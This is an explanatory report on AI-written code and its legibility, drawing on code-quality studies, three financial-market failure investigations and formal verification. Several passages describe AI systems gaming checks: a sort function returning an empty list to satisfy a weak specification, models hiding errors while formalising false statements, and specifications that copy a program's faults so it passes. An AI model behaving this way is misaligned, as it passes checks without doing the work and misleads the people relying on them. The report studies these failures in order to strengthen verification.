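They found 484,366 problems. About 89% were "code smells", which make code harder to understand or change but don't break it. Another 6% were errors that could make the program fail, and 4.7% were security risks. In one case, Claude Code wrote an error handler that caught every error and did nothing about it, which the maintainers fixed within hours. In another, the agent Devin passed a value called `cache` that did not exist in that part of the program, and the fix took 42 days.

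Only 9.1% of the commits introduced a problem, but those that did introduced more than 17 on average. Of the problems the researchers could track, 22.7% were still present at the end. This share did not fall steadily with age. It was 21.3% for problems less than three months old, 28.2% at three to six months, 19.4% at six to nine months and 22.8% beyond that. The age groups are hard to compare because the older commits came from earlier models and partly from different projects.

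Liu and colleagues chose not to compare AI code with human code, because a commit without an AI signature may still contain AI code. Earlier researchers found that smells in human-written code can also linger for a long time, so 22.7% might be no worse than usual. The assistants removed slightly more smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about three security problems for every two they removed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the reported problems by hand and found that about one in seven was a false alarm.

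Most of these problems, such as unused variables, do little to stop a reader from understanding the code. A handler that discards errors does more harm, because it hides the evidence needed to work out what went wrong.

### Five versions of the same thing

Static analysis looks at one file at a time, so it can't detect whether a program still holds together. A study by GitClear and GitKraken comes closer. It covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026, and LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports how they changed as AI spread:

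| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Repeated blocks of five or more lines | +81% |
| Code that suppresses errors | +47% |
| Calls from new code to other functions | −35% |
| Moving and reworking existing code | −70% |
| Updating or removing code untouched for a year | −74% |

Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive and the report's author, says that AI creates a new package every time somebody wants something. A company can end up with five implementations that are "similar yet different". If all five calculated a customer's discount, a new programmer could read any one of them in a minute, but to change the discount they would have to find all five and work out which differences are deliberate.

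GitClear sells software for measuring code changes, and GitKraken sells tools for managing them, so both have a commercial interest in companies worrying about this. The recorded share of AI-assisted commits doesn't fully explain the 70% fall in moved code. Those commits made up a quarter of the total, so if all commits were the same size, they could have reduced the amount of moved code by at most 25%, even if none of them moved a line. Either AI-assisted commits are much larger than the rest, or a lot of AI use went unrecorded, or people also stopped tidying up their code.

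Growth in new code could by itself produce part of the fall. If GitClear measures work on old code as a share of all changes, a nearly fourfold rise in total output would cut that share by 74% even if developers did as much of that work as before. The old code would be as well maintained as before, but there would be much more code that might need the same work later.

### Debt in people's heads

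*Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) also uses the term "cognitive debt" for the gap between a company's code and its people's understanding of it. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria, has used the term for a team's loss of shared understanding. Osmani retells her example of a student team that, in the seventh week of its project, could no longer make a simple change without breaking something. This was mainly because nobody could explain why the team had made its design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together, and less because the code was messy.

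The idea is older than AI coding tools. In 1985 the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programming consists mainly of building a theory of what the program does and why, and that this theory exists in the programmers' minds. On his view, a program can lose its theory when those programmers leave, even if the code stays the same. When AI writes the code, a team may never form the theory at all.

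Ahmad, in *Comprehension Debt In Genai-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, analysed 621 diaries that 207 undergraduates kept over eight weeks of a software project, and found four habits that built up comprehension debt. Students accepted code as a black box, used code that didn't suit their project, lost skills by depending on the tools, and skipped checking. Other students used AI to help them understand the code, which reduced the debt. Diaries can reveal such habits but can't establish how much each one reduces understanding, and students have less reason than employees to care about a program after the course ends.

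Ahmad argues that comprehension debt differs from technical debt (shortcuts in the code) because it belongs to the team, not the codebase. A company therefore can't find it with the tools that Liu and Harding used, or remove it by having an agent clean up the files. Osmani adds that the usual management figures may all look healthy, since the tests pass and the team finishes more work. People notice the debt when something breaks, and an Anthropic employee said of such days, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

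The growing volume of code makes the problem worse. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If a colleague used to spend half an hour a day reading one engineer's changes, reading them as carefully would now take four hours. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

The best evidence that this happens elsewhere is from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used records of some 300 million work events, including code changes, tasks and calendar entries, at 718 companies. Because the companies adopted AI at different times, the study could compare those that had just started with those that hadn't yet. Coding agents led to 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. But reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. The number of tasks the companies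 completed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

So people at these companies were still reading the code up to March 2026, and reading it limited the gains. For a manager who sees those figures, the obvious way to speed things up is to have people read less of the code.

### Teams that don't read

Amplifying examined 268 merged pull requests from July and August 2026, all by agents and all in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. In 56% of them, nobody other than the author had reviewed the change. The author may still have read it, so this doesn't measure how much code went unread, and small projects often skipped review before AI. People reviewed nearly all of the Copilot agent's work, but most changes by OpenAI's Codex and by Devin were merged without a second person reviewing them.

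A few teams forbid people to read the code. StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to company systems, described one such team in February 2026. Its three members don't allow people to write or review code. They write scenarios describing what a user should be able to do, and hide them from the coding agents so that the agents can't write code merely to pass. The team tests the software on these scenarios using imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, and a language model judges how often the result would satisfy the user. The team reported that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour, but it gave no fault rate that could be compared with that of a team that reads its code.

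People can read the scenarios, but a scenario, unlike a FORTRAN program, doesn't specify most of what the machine will compute. Osmani's objection to relying on tests also applies here, since nobody can test for behaviour they haven't thought of. His example is an item on a screen that turns completely transparent when the user drags it. No programmer would think to test for that, but anyone who tried the program would notice it. He also doubts that reviewing a written specification can replace reviewing the code, because two engineers can follow the same specification and produce programs that behave differently in many ways, and a specification detailed enough to prevent this is more or less the program itself.

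OpenAI's Codex team is less strict. It makes human review optional and has agents enforce its rules for good code. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. When the company tested that reviewer on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Anthropic points out that excellent engineers had missed those bugs.

### Languages for machines alone

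If nobody will read the code, there is less reason to write it in a language designed for people. Indentation and long keywords help human readers, but a model has to process them as extra tokens. *AI Coders Are Among Us* (Zhensu Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes SimPy, a version of Python with most of these features removed. It used 13.5% fewer tokens than Python with one model and 10.4% fewer with another, and the models did about as well on programming tasks. SimPy is hard for people to read, but a converter can turn it back into ordinary Python exactly, because the two have the same underlying structure.

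A saving of 10 to 14% is small when the price of AI falls by much more than that every year. A new language also starts with no libraries and no programs for models to learn from. Other programmers have published experimental languages for agents, but there is little sign that anyone builds products in them. The agents' visible work is in languages people already used. In October 2026, 42.6% of public pull requests in Swift, Apple's language for phone apps, carried an agent's mark. If competition were rewarding strange code, as it rewarded strange designs in Nvidia's adders, the strangeness ought to appear first in the languages agents use.

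### What companies gain by not reading

Code, then, stays mostly legible, but people stop reading it. Duplicated functions and hidden errors do make whole programs harder to follow, but nothing suggests that these flaws help the programs succeed. A tidy version made with the same tools would probably sell just as well, and an agent can use clear names and short functions with almost no extra work.

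Amplifying found that Devin's changes took a median of 1.82 hours to merge when a person reviewed them and 20 minutes when nobody did. The reviewed changes may have been larger or riskier, and some of the delay was probably just waiting, so the difference of an hour and a half is a very rough estimate of the time it takes to keep one change legible to people. Companies have a clear motive to save that time by skipping review. It is unknown whether those that skip it then take customers from those that don't, because none of these studies connects review habits to sales or survival. The third part of the test, whether artifacts win because people can't follow them, therefore has no answer yet for software. If such companies do win, it will be for much the same reason that Alpöge's proof did, because explaining and checking take time.

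It is also hard to use observational data to separate the effects of AI from those of the circumstances in which people use it. A team that is behind schedule copies code, postpones cleaning up and turns to AI for help, so its repository would show all the symptoms GitClear describes even if AI had caused none of them. Managers also press engineers to use AI. Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in some groups by the end of 2025, according to internal documents described in TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Engineers with such a target may accept changes they would otherwise have rewritten.

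Studies that use the timing of adoption deal with this better. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and trials delay some companies more than others for reasons unrelated to how fast they are growing. Liu and colleagues cite a similar study by He and others of 807 repositories that adopted the coding tool Cursor. The projects sped up only temporarily, but their code remained more complex. A team may still adopt Cursor because a deadline is coming, and no study of timing can completely rule that out.

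A company that hasn't read its code can still read it later, whereas no one can find a short explanation for an artifact that has none. But the amount of unread code grows quickly. At ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week, one person would need about 16 months to read the million lines that OpenAI's team produced in five months.

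## Failure investigations: what it cost when nobody could explain the system

A company that puts off reading its code may end up reading it during a failure, while losing money by the minute. Financial regulators' investigations of three market failures, in 2010, 2012 and 2022, show in unusual detail what that can cost, because exchanges time-stamp their trades and firms have to answer regulators' questions. People wrote the programs in all three, and a programmer with access could have read every line.

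Learning enough about a failure to stop the damage and working out why it happened can take very different amounts of time. The date of an official report is a poor guide to either, since regulators also need time for legal drafting and settling fines.

### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then regained nearly all of it in the next fifteen minutes. No news that day could explain the swing, according to Laughlin et al. (2016). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated it together.

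Their report starts at 2:32 that afternoon, when prices were already volatile and buyers scarce. A mutual fund group set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It left the selling to a program with a simple rule:

$$\text{contracts to sell}=0.09\times\text{contracts traded in the previous minute}$$

The rule ignored price and time. It treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more, but volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth without wanting to keep them. In a hypothetical market trading 10,000 contracts a minute, the program would sell 900 a minute and finish in 83 minutes. If panic pushed volume to 40,000 a minute, it would sell 3,600 a minute and finish in 21.

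*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) describes how the shock spread widely within minutes as arbitragers, who profit from price differences between markets, moved to other venues. Then an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices recovered, so the safeguard helped stop the fall before anyone had diagnosed it.

Explaining the crash took much longer. The two agencies published preliminary findings after twelve days (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). By then the SEC had analysed trades in more than 19 billion shares, along with the best prices on every exchange for over 7,800 securities in each millisecond of the day. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) called the resulting 151 pages and six working hypotheses "not very illuminating". According to FIA's *Special Report* (2010),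 staff had still not identified the exact causes on 24 May. Others blamed currency movements, a hedge fund's purchase of options, or "quote stuffing" (flooding exchanges with orders to slow down competitors). The final findings came out on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

They did not settle the matter. Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit". More than five years later, Laughlin and co-authors published the first millisecond-by-millisecond analysis of the whole order book, which includes offers that nobody accepted as well as completed trades. By then American authorities had accused a trader, Navinder Sarao, of spoofing, or placing orders he meant to cancel, and researchers could use the new data to test whether such orders had moved prices. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing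 the Flash Crash* reports that the paper found an anomaly in the time stamps on trades. The anomaly suggested that the market was receiving increasingly out-of-date prices for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. If so, some traders and programs were responding to old prices.

A more readable selling program would hardly have helped, because its rule already fits on one line. A reader might have objected that the rule set no minimum price, but couldn't have predicted from it how everyone else's programs would respond. Investigators mainly needed a single record of who had done what across all the markets. The SEC approved a plan for such a record, the Consolidated Audit Trail, in 2012. Fortune (2015) reported that five years after the crash, nobody had built it yet and that it could cost as much as $500 million. It now exists, but WatersTechnology's *The Consolidated Audit Trail faces an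 uncertain fate* describes continuing pressure from politicians and exchanges.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of American share trading. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces its failure on 1 August 2012 to a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

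Power Peg belonged to a program that split large "parent" orders into small "child" orders and sent those to market. In simplified form, it worked like this:

```
while (filled < ordered)
    send_child_order();
```

Another part of the code counted the shares bought or sold so far and stopped the loop once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, nothing would have stopped the loop. The two lines above still look correct, and a programmer would have to know about the move to see the problem.

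In July 2012 Knight wrote code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, intending it to replace an old feature called Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, so on the eighth the flag still turned on Power Peg.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending child orders continuously. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million.

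Before trading began that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled", starting at 8:01. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to orders. The account also held positions from other sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones had come from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display account limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

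Knight also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technology team tried to find the problem while the orders kept going out. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the losses worse. Removing the code was a sensible thing to try, because the trouble had started right after the release.

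Knight could have prevented the failure with ordinary housekeeping for readability, such as deleting the dead code or giving the new feature its own flag. But reading the new source code that day wouldn't have revealed the fault, because the eighth server wasn't running it. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation or a procedure for acting on the emails could have averted the failure. Even without a diagnosis, a quick way to shut the system down would have saved most of the money. At a constant rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $51 million if it had disconnected after five minutes.

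### The 2022 Nordic flash crash

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, follows the order through the bank's systems:

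| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits the trader could not override | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading algorithm | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Less than a third of 1% of the basket was sold, but that was 24 times what the trader had intended to sell. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes. The sales took place in thirteen countries, including Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland, which is why people call it the Nordic flash crash.

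The trader had checked the size of the order. A field on the screen was supposed to multiply the number of units by the latest price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which matched the 58 million the trader expected. Because market data was missing, a warning about the basket's total value also showed only that the system couldn't find the figure.

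That warning was one of 711 in a single pop-up box that showed 18 lines at a time. Without scrolling down, the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden, then clicked "OK" on another box that did show the total, about $196 billion.

The selling began at 8:56. At 9:07 the trader looked at a separate risk screen, saw a large and growing bet against European shares where there should have been a bet in their favour, and went back to find the mistake. It took until 9:10 to cancel the order.

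None of the bank's monitoring teams had warned the trader. The desk responsible for monitoring was covering for colleagues on leave and did not escalate any of 284 alerts about the size of the orders. Its staff were phoning other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market had dropped. A second team's software filtered out nearly all the relevant alerts. That team emailed the desk twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

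Citigroup lost $48 million. Its two regulators together fined it £61.6 million two years later, but the bank had known the immediate cause within 15 minutes and had tightened its main limits by 13 May. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees large banks' soundness, nobody had found the gaps earlier because Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them.

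Better legibility would have helped more here than in the other two cases. A short warning that the basket was more than 7,000 times the intended size might have been enough, though the software had no record of what the trader intended and could only have compared the basket with usual orders. Citigroup's New York desk had a more dependable safeguard. Since 2013, its system had cancelled any basket above a fixed total value, which was $4 billion in 2022. The London desk had no such limit. If it had, the system would have cancelled the basket whether or not the trader read the warnings.

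### When every part is readable

A programmer reading one line every ten seconds could have read about 270 lines of code in the 45 minutes that Knight's failure lasted. Even a well-written program would have been too long to study while the losses mounted. The causes also lay in interactions between parts. Knight's flag had different meanings on different servers, Citigroup's missing price happened to produce a reassuring number, and the 2010 selling program responded to volume that other traders were creating.

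Diagnosis times seem to have differed in large part because of the number of parties involved. At Citigroup, one person had made the mistake and could recognise it from a single screen. In 2010 the investigators had to reconstruct what thousands of traders had done in several markets, and six years later researchers were still finding relevant data.

These investigations would presumably have been slower if opaque parts had replaced readable ones. The 2010 investigators could look up the fund's 9% rule. If the fund had used a neural network instead, they would have had to run experiments to find out how it responded when volume jumped. We can't estimate from these three cases how much longer that would take, but they show that failures can be expensive and hard to explain even without opaque models.

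### Outages and AI-written code

The software company Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Respondents also reported that 35% of AI-generated code reached customers before their engineers fully understood it. Undo sells debugging tools, so it has a commercial interest in these findings.

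The 81% is also less alarming than it sounds. Suppose AI writes 45% of a company's code, in line with recent estimates, and that its code fails exactly as often as human code. A company with three incidents in six months would then have an 83% chance that AI-written code caused at least one of them:

$$1-0.55^3\approx0.83$$

To learn whether AI code is worse, Undo would have had to ask how many incidents each company had and whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty lines in each incident.

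In the same survey, 93% of respondents said an AI hallucination had led their staff to the wrong root cause of a problem. If this happens often, AI tools may lengthen some investigations even when they didn't contribute to the original fault. The survey results don't include how often it happened or how much time it wasted.

A survey answer is much weaker evidence than an order like the SEC's, which names the feature, the server and the missing check. Researchers can trace faults just as precisely in public repositories, as Liu and colleagues did with the undefined value that took 42 days to fix. For a large outage, outsiders depend on what the company publishes. In *Software is breaking down at a systemic level*, Breck-McKye (2026) complains that companies such as Microsoft don't disclose whether they built their broken systems with AI.

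When a company does publish a cause, it may have nothing to do with AI. In October 2025 a failure in DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, spread through the company's cloud. According to Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, Amazon traced the failure to a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in a certain order. The fault was in an automated system for managing internet addresses, and it erased the address that other systems used to reach DynamoDB in one region. The published account does not attribute the fault to AI-written code. Hall warns that people who blame every outage on a language model will miss the mechanism that needs fixing.

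### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures followed within two weeks of that warning. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) list the main ones in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Microsoft's email and workplace tools went down on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages on 17 November.

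Many people suspected AI or a cyberattack. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the disruptions were linked or that an attack had caused them, and Microsoft added that its outage did not stem from "AI / agents". The published causes were mostly mundane. JPMorgan described a software bug and Apple an internal update, while officials finally blamed the grounding on newly installed fibre-optic cable, according to Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*

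*AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises Microsoft's initial report, which traced the company's failure partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix. Microsoft installed the fix in July on the servers that stand in front of its workplace tools. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load, which didn't occur for more than three months. Woodruff believes Microsoft's denial and finds it more worrying than an admission would have been, because it means the old process of human writing, review and testing missed the bug. Microsoft's brief statement doesn't specify who or what wrote the fix, so there is some room for doubt about this.

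AI did play an indirect part in some of the trouble. In October the security firm Wiz had used AI tools to find a way to take over websites that run on PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of the world's sites. Organisations hurried to install the fix before attackers could use the flaw. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) report that hurried patches also contributed to outages at banks.

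In this case AI wrote none of the failed code, but it increased the need for people to understand the system. Once a flaw is public, each day spent testing the fix leaves the system open to attack for another day. A team that knows its system well can quickly judge what a patch might break. Without that knowledge, a team has to either test slowly or release the patch and risk breaking something. AI tools that find more flaws will make teams face that choice more often.

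### What investigators don't see

Knight and Citigroup could not have kept their failures quiet, because they moved prices on public exchanges. During Knight's 45-minute failure, 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. A program that overcharged every customer by 1% might run for years before anyone complained. Investigations therefore provide the most evidence about sudden, visible failures, and they will understate what illegible systems cost if those systems tend to go wrong slowly.

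Near misses also tend to stay private until something worse happens. In October 2011 Knight accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking what other erroneous orders might get through. In May 2018 Citigroup meant to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, but the exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase in time but didn't notice the rejected sale until too late. The purchase drove up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million. These incidents were chances to learn how the systems interacted, with relatively small losses. The public heard about them only because regulators were investigating larger ones.

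Headline losses can also overstate the cost to society. Knight's $460 million loss was ruinous for the firm. But much of that money went to the people who traded with it, some of whom got better prices than they would have otherwise, so society as a whole lost much less.

Investigators also don't add up what automation saves on ordinary days, although the SEC and the FCA both acknowledge that it makes trading faster and cheaper. If automation saved investors a tenth of a cent a share, the savings across the whole market would exceed Knight's loss in about five weeks at the trading volume of 6 May 2010, an unusually busy day. But these savings come from automation, and Knight could have contributed just as much to them if it had deleted Power Peg in 2003.

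## Tests of substitutes for reading: formal verification, machine reviewers and explanations

Knight Capital could have avoided most of its losses without anyone reading its program. Legibility may matter less in other cases too, if something else can replace a human reader. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) says he would rather have an AI prove mathematically that its code is correct than have people review it, and if it could do that, he would prefer its code to handcrafted code. Companies also have AI models review code, and lenders use statistical methods to explain the decisions of models that nobody can read.

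### Proofs about compiled programs

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification for every allowed input. For decades it was too expensive for most software. The core of the seL4 operating system has only 8,700 lines of C, but according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for each line of code.

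In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the team turned existing tests into proofs. These tests were small programs for fuzzing, which feeds software huge numbers of partly random inputs to find crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, the proof checker formerly called Coq, checked them.

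The proofs come to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs let a malicious file make libexpat, a library for reading XML, write past the end of its allotted memory.

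Anthropic's proof took a few weeks and seL4's took 20 person-years, but they proved different things. The seL4 proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires, whereas a program that ignored its input and exited would satisfy Anthropic's theorem. Anthropic's theorem also describes a simplified computer with one thread, a fixed amount of memory and a RISC-V processor, a design that few servers use. OpenNET notes that the theorem doesn't cover faults involving several threads, code loaded while the program runs, or misbehaving hardware. The security firm Zellic has since extended this kind of proof to programs for the x86 processors in most servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes Zellic's proof is the first to cover everything a Linux process does while running such a program.

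Google DeepMind went beyond crashes in November, when its agents proved that a compiled program using the messaging app Signal's code keeps messages secret and authentic. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) mentions more than three million lines of proof, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) cites 6.5 million, a figure from the research paper. The length of the proof matters less than the 26,000 lines of security specifications and processor description that people have to trust. At ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week, a person could read those in under two weeks, but would need almost nine years for 6.5 million lines of proof. Verification still requires reading here, but it has made the job small enough for a person to do.

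The agents also flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. However, the proof doesn't cover key generation, and an attacker who can guess a key doesn't need to break anything else.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

A correct proof of a careless specification can be worthless. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list, and specifies only that no number in the output may be larger than the one after it. An AI system could submit this:

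```
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the function meets the specification, and a proof checker would be right to accept the proof. Fixing the specification takes more care than one might expect. For the input [2, 1, 2], each row below adds a requirement to the ones above it:

| Requirement | An output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | [ ] |
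| Every number in the output is in the input | [ ] |
| Every number in the input is in the output | [1, 2] |
| The output is as long as the input | [1, 1, 2] |
| Each number appears equally often in both | [1, 2, 2] |

Only the last row rules out every wrong answer. Real specifications can also allow wrong answers. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists share. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated the specification "strong", but a function that always returned an empty list would have met it.

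An automated check found the gap by taking an example with a known right answer, corrupting the answer, and testing whether the specification rejected it. In the sorting example, replacing [1, 2, 2] with an empty list would expose the flaws in the first two rows. This works before anyone has written the program, but somebody still has to know the right answers. Lahiri argues more broadly that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct, because nobody else knows what the user meant.

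AI now writes specifications too, and often gets them wrong. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five language models write specifications and proofs for Rust programs. From the 13,716 results, they took those the verifier accepted and checked whether each specification was nontrivial, gave the right verdict on examples, and matched a reference specification. Only 42.3% got through all three checks without a problem. One specification, for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection, fixed the length of the result but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would have allowed [9].

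The true share of good specifications may be higher than 42.3%, because the software sometimes fails to prove that equivalent specifications match. Wang and colleagues also picked out 61 suspicious reference specifications for review and found probable defects in 36.

A model can also turn a false statement into a true one while translating it into formal language. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reproduces an example in which a model had to translate "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51". The statement is false, because 3^(x+2) is 45. But the model declared x to be a whole number, and no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. The condition is therefore never met, which makes the formal statement true whatever it concludes. The example comes from *FaithformBench* (2026), which found that among models trained for this kind of translation, those better at translating correct statements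 were also more likely to hide errors in wrong ones.

The danger is greater when the model writing the specification can see the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) calls specifications "misled" when they copy a program's fault into the requirements. If a payroll program omits overtime, a misled specification would omit it too, and the program would pass. Even translating an existing specification is risky. *CompCert4Lean* (2026), about agents that moved a verified C compiler from Rocq to Lean in six weeks, warns that Lean will accept a valid proof of a wrongly translated statement.

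Specifications are much shorter than proofs, so people could read them instead. To test how well people do this, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people formal rules for a team in a simple game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that followed the rules would win. Participants could answer that the rules worked, that they allowed a loss, or that no plan could satisfy them. Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rules worked, so someone who always answered "they work" would have scored about 50%.

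People tended to approve rules that allowed a loss, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the symbols into English did not significantly help. Participants familiar with formal methods did better, but they tended to be overconfident. Most of the 62 participants had little such training and were new to the game, so a bank's engineers would probably do better with rules about their own payment system. Still, a company can't assume that people can understand a specification just because it is short.

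People may find it easier to judge examples. TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. For example, it might ask whether a program that finds the elements shared by [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should return [2] or [2, 2]. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. Those were small benchmark tasks, and in a large program many disagreements would concern cases the user had never considered.

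Another remedy is to use a readable program as the specification, as chip engineers do when they check an adder against `a + b`. Amazon does something similar for Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to the slide deck *Lean*, engineers keep a model of Cedar in Lean that is about a tenth the size of the production code, and compare the two on roughly 100 million random tests every night. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents write a faster version of a function and prove, rather than just test, that it always gives the same result as the old one. Whole applications gained less speed than single functions, and in four scenarios they gained none. Still, a company could sell the unreadable fast version while its programmers read the slow one, though the fast version would inherit any mistake in the slow one.

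### When the reviewer is another model

A machine reviewer needs no formal specification. It reads the code much as a human reviewer would, using what it has learned about programs and the people who use them. It might therefore flag a sorting function that always returns an empty list, even if the specification allowed it.

The share of faults that machine reviewers catch depends on the kind of fault. Anthropic's reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. In a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, models judging AI-written specifications for Rust programs missed a quarter of the failures. These models may have done better because the specifications were for benchmark tasks. *AfterVibe* (2026) reports that running specifications on examples catches errors that a model misses when it only reads the specifications. A catch rate also means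 little without a count of false alarms, since a reviewer that objected to every change would catch every bug.

Models seem to find more bugs when they have to prove something about the code. According to a summary on the link-sharing site backlist, leading models overlooked bugs in the C++ code of Monad, a blockchain, during ordinary review but found them while trying to build Rocq proofs about the code. A reviewer can skim past an awkward case, but Rocq's kernel rejects a proof with a missing case. Writing such proofs is also starting to take less human work. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and the developers wouldn't be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of the work.

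In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used this approach on the program that runs most Python code. Their agents copied its functions into Lean line by line, tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then proved facts about it. A function counted as finished only after an agent that had not written the copy accepted the work. By November they had finished 16% of the program and filed 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

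The second agent would add little if it made the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose a program has 100 faults and each of two reviewers catches 60. If they err independently, the second catches 60% of the 40 faults that the first missed, leaving 16. If the second misses 34 of those 40, the extra review catches only six more faults. The same problem arises when a model checks its own code, because it has already removed the faults it can detect, and those that remain are disproportionately ones it can't.

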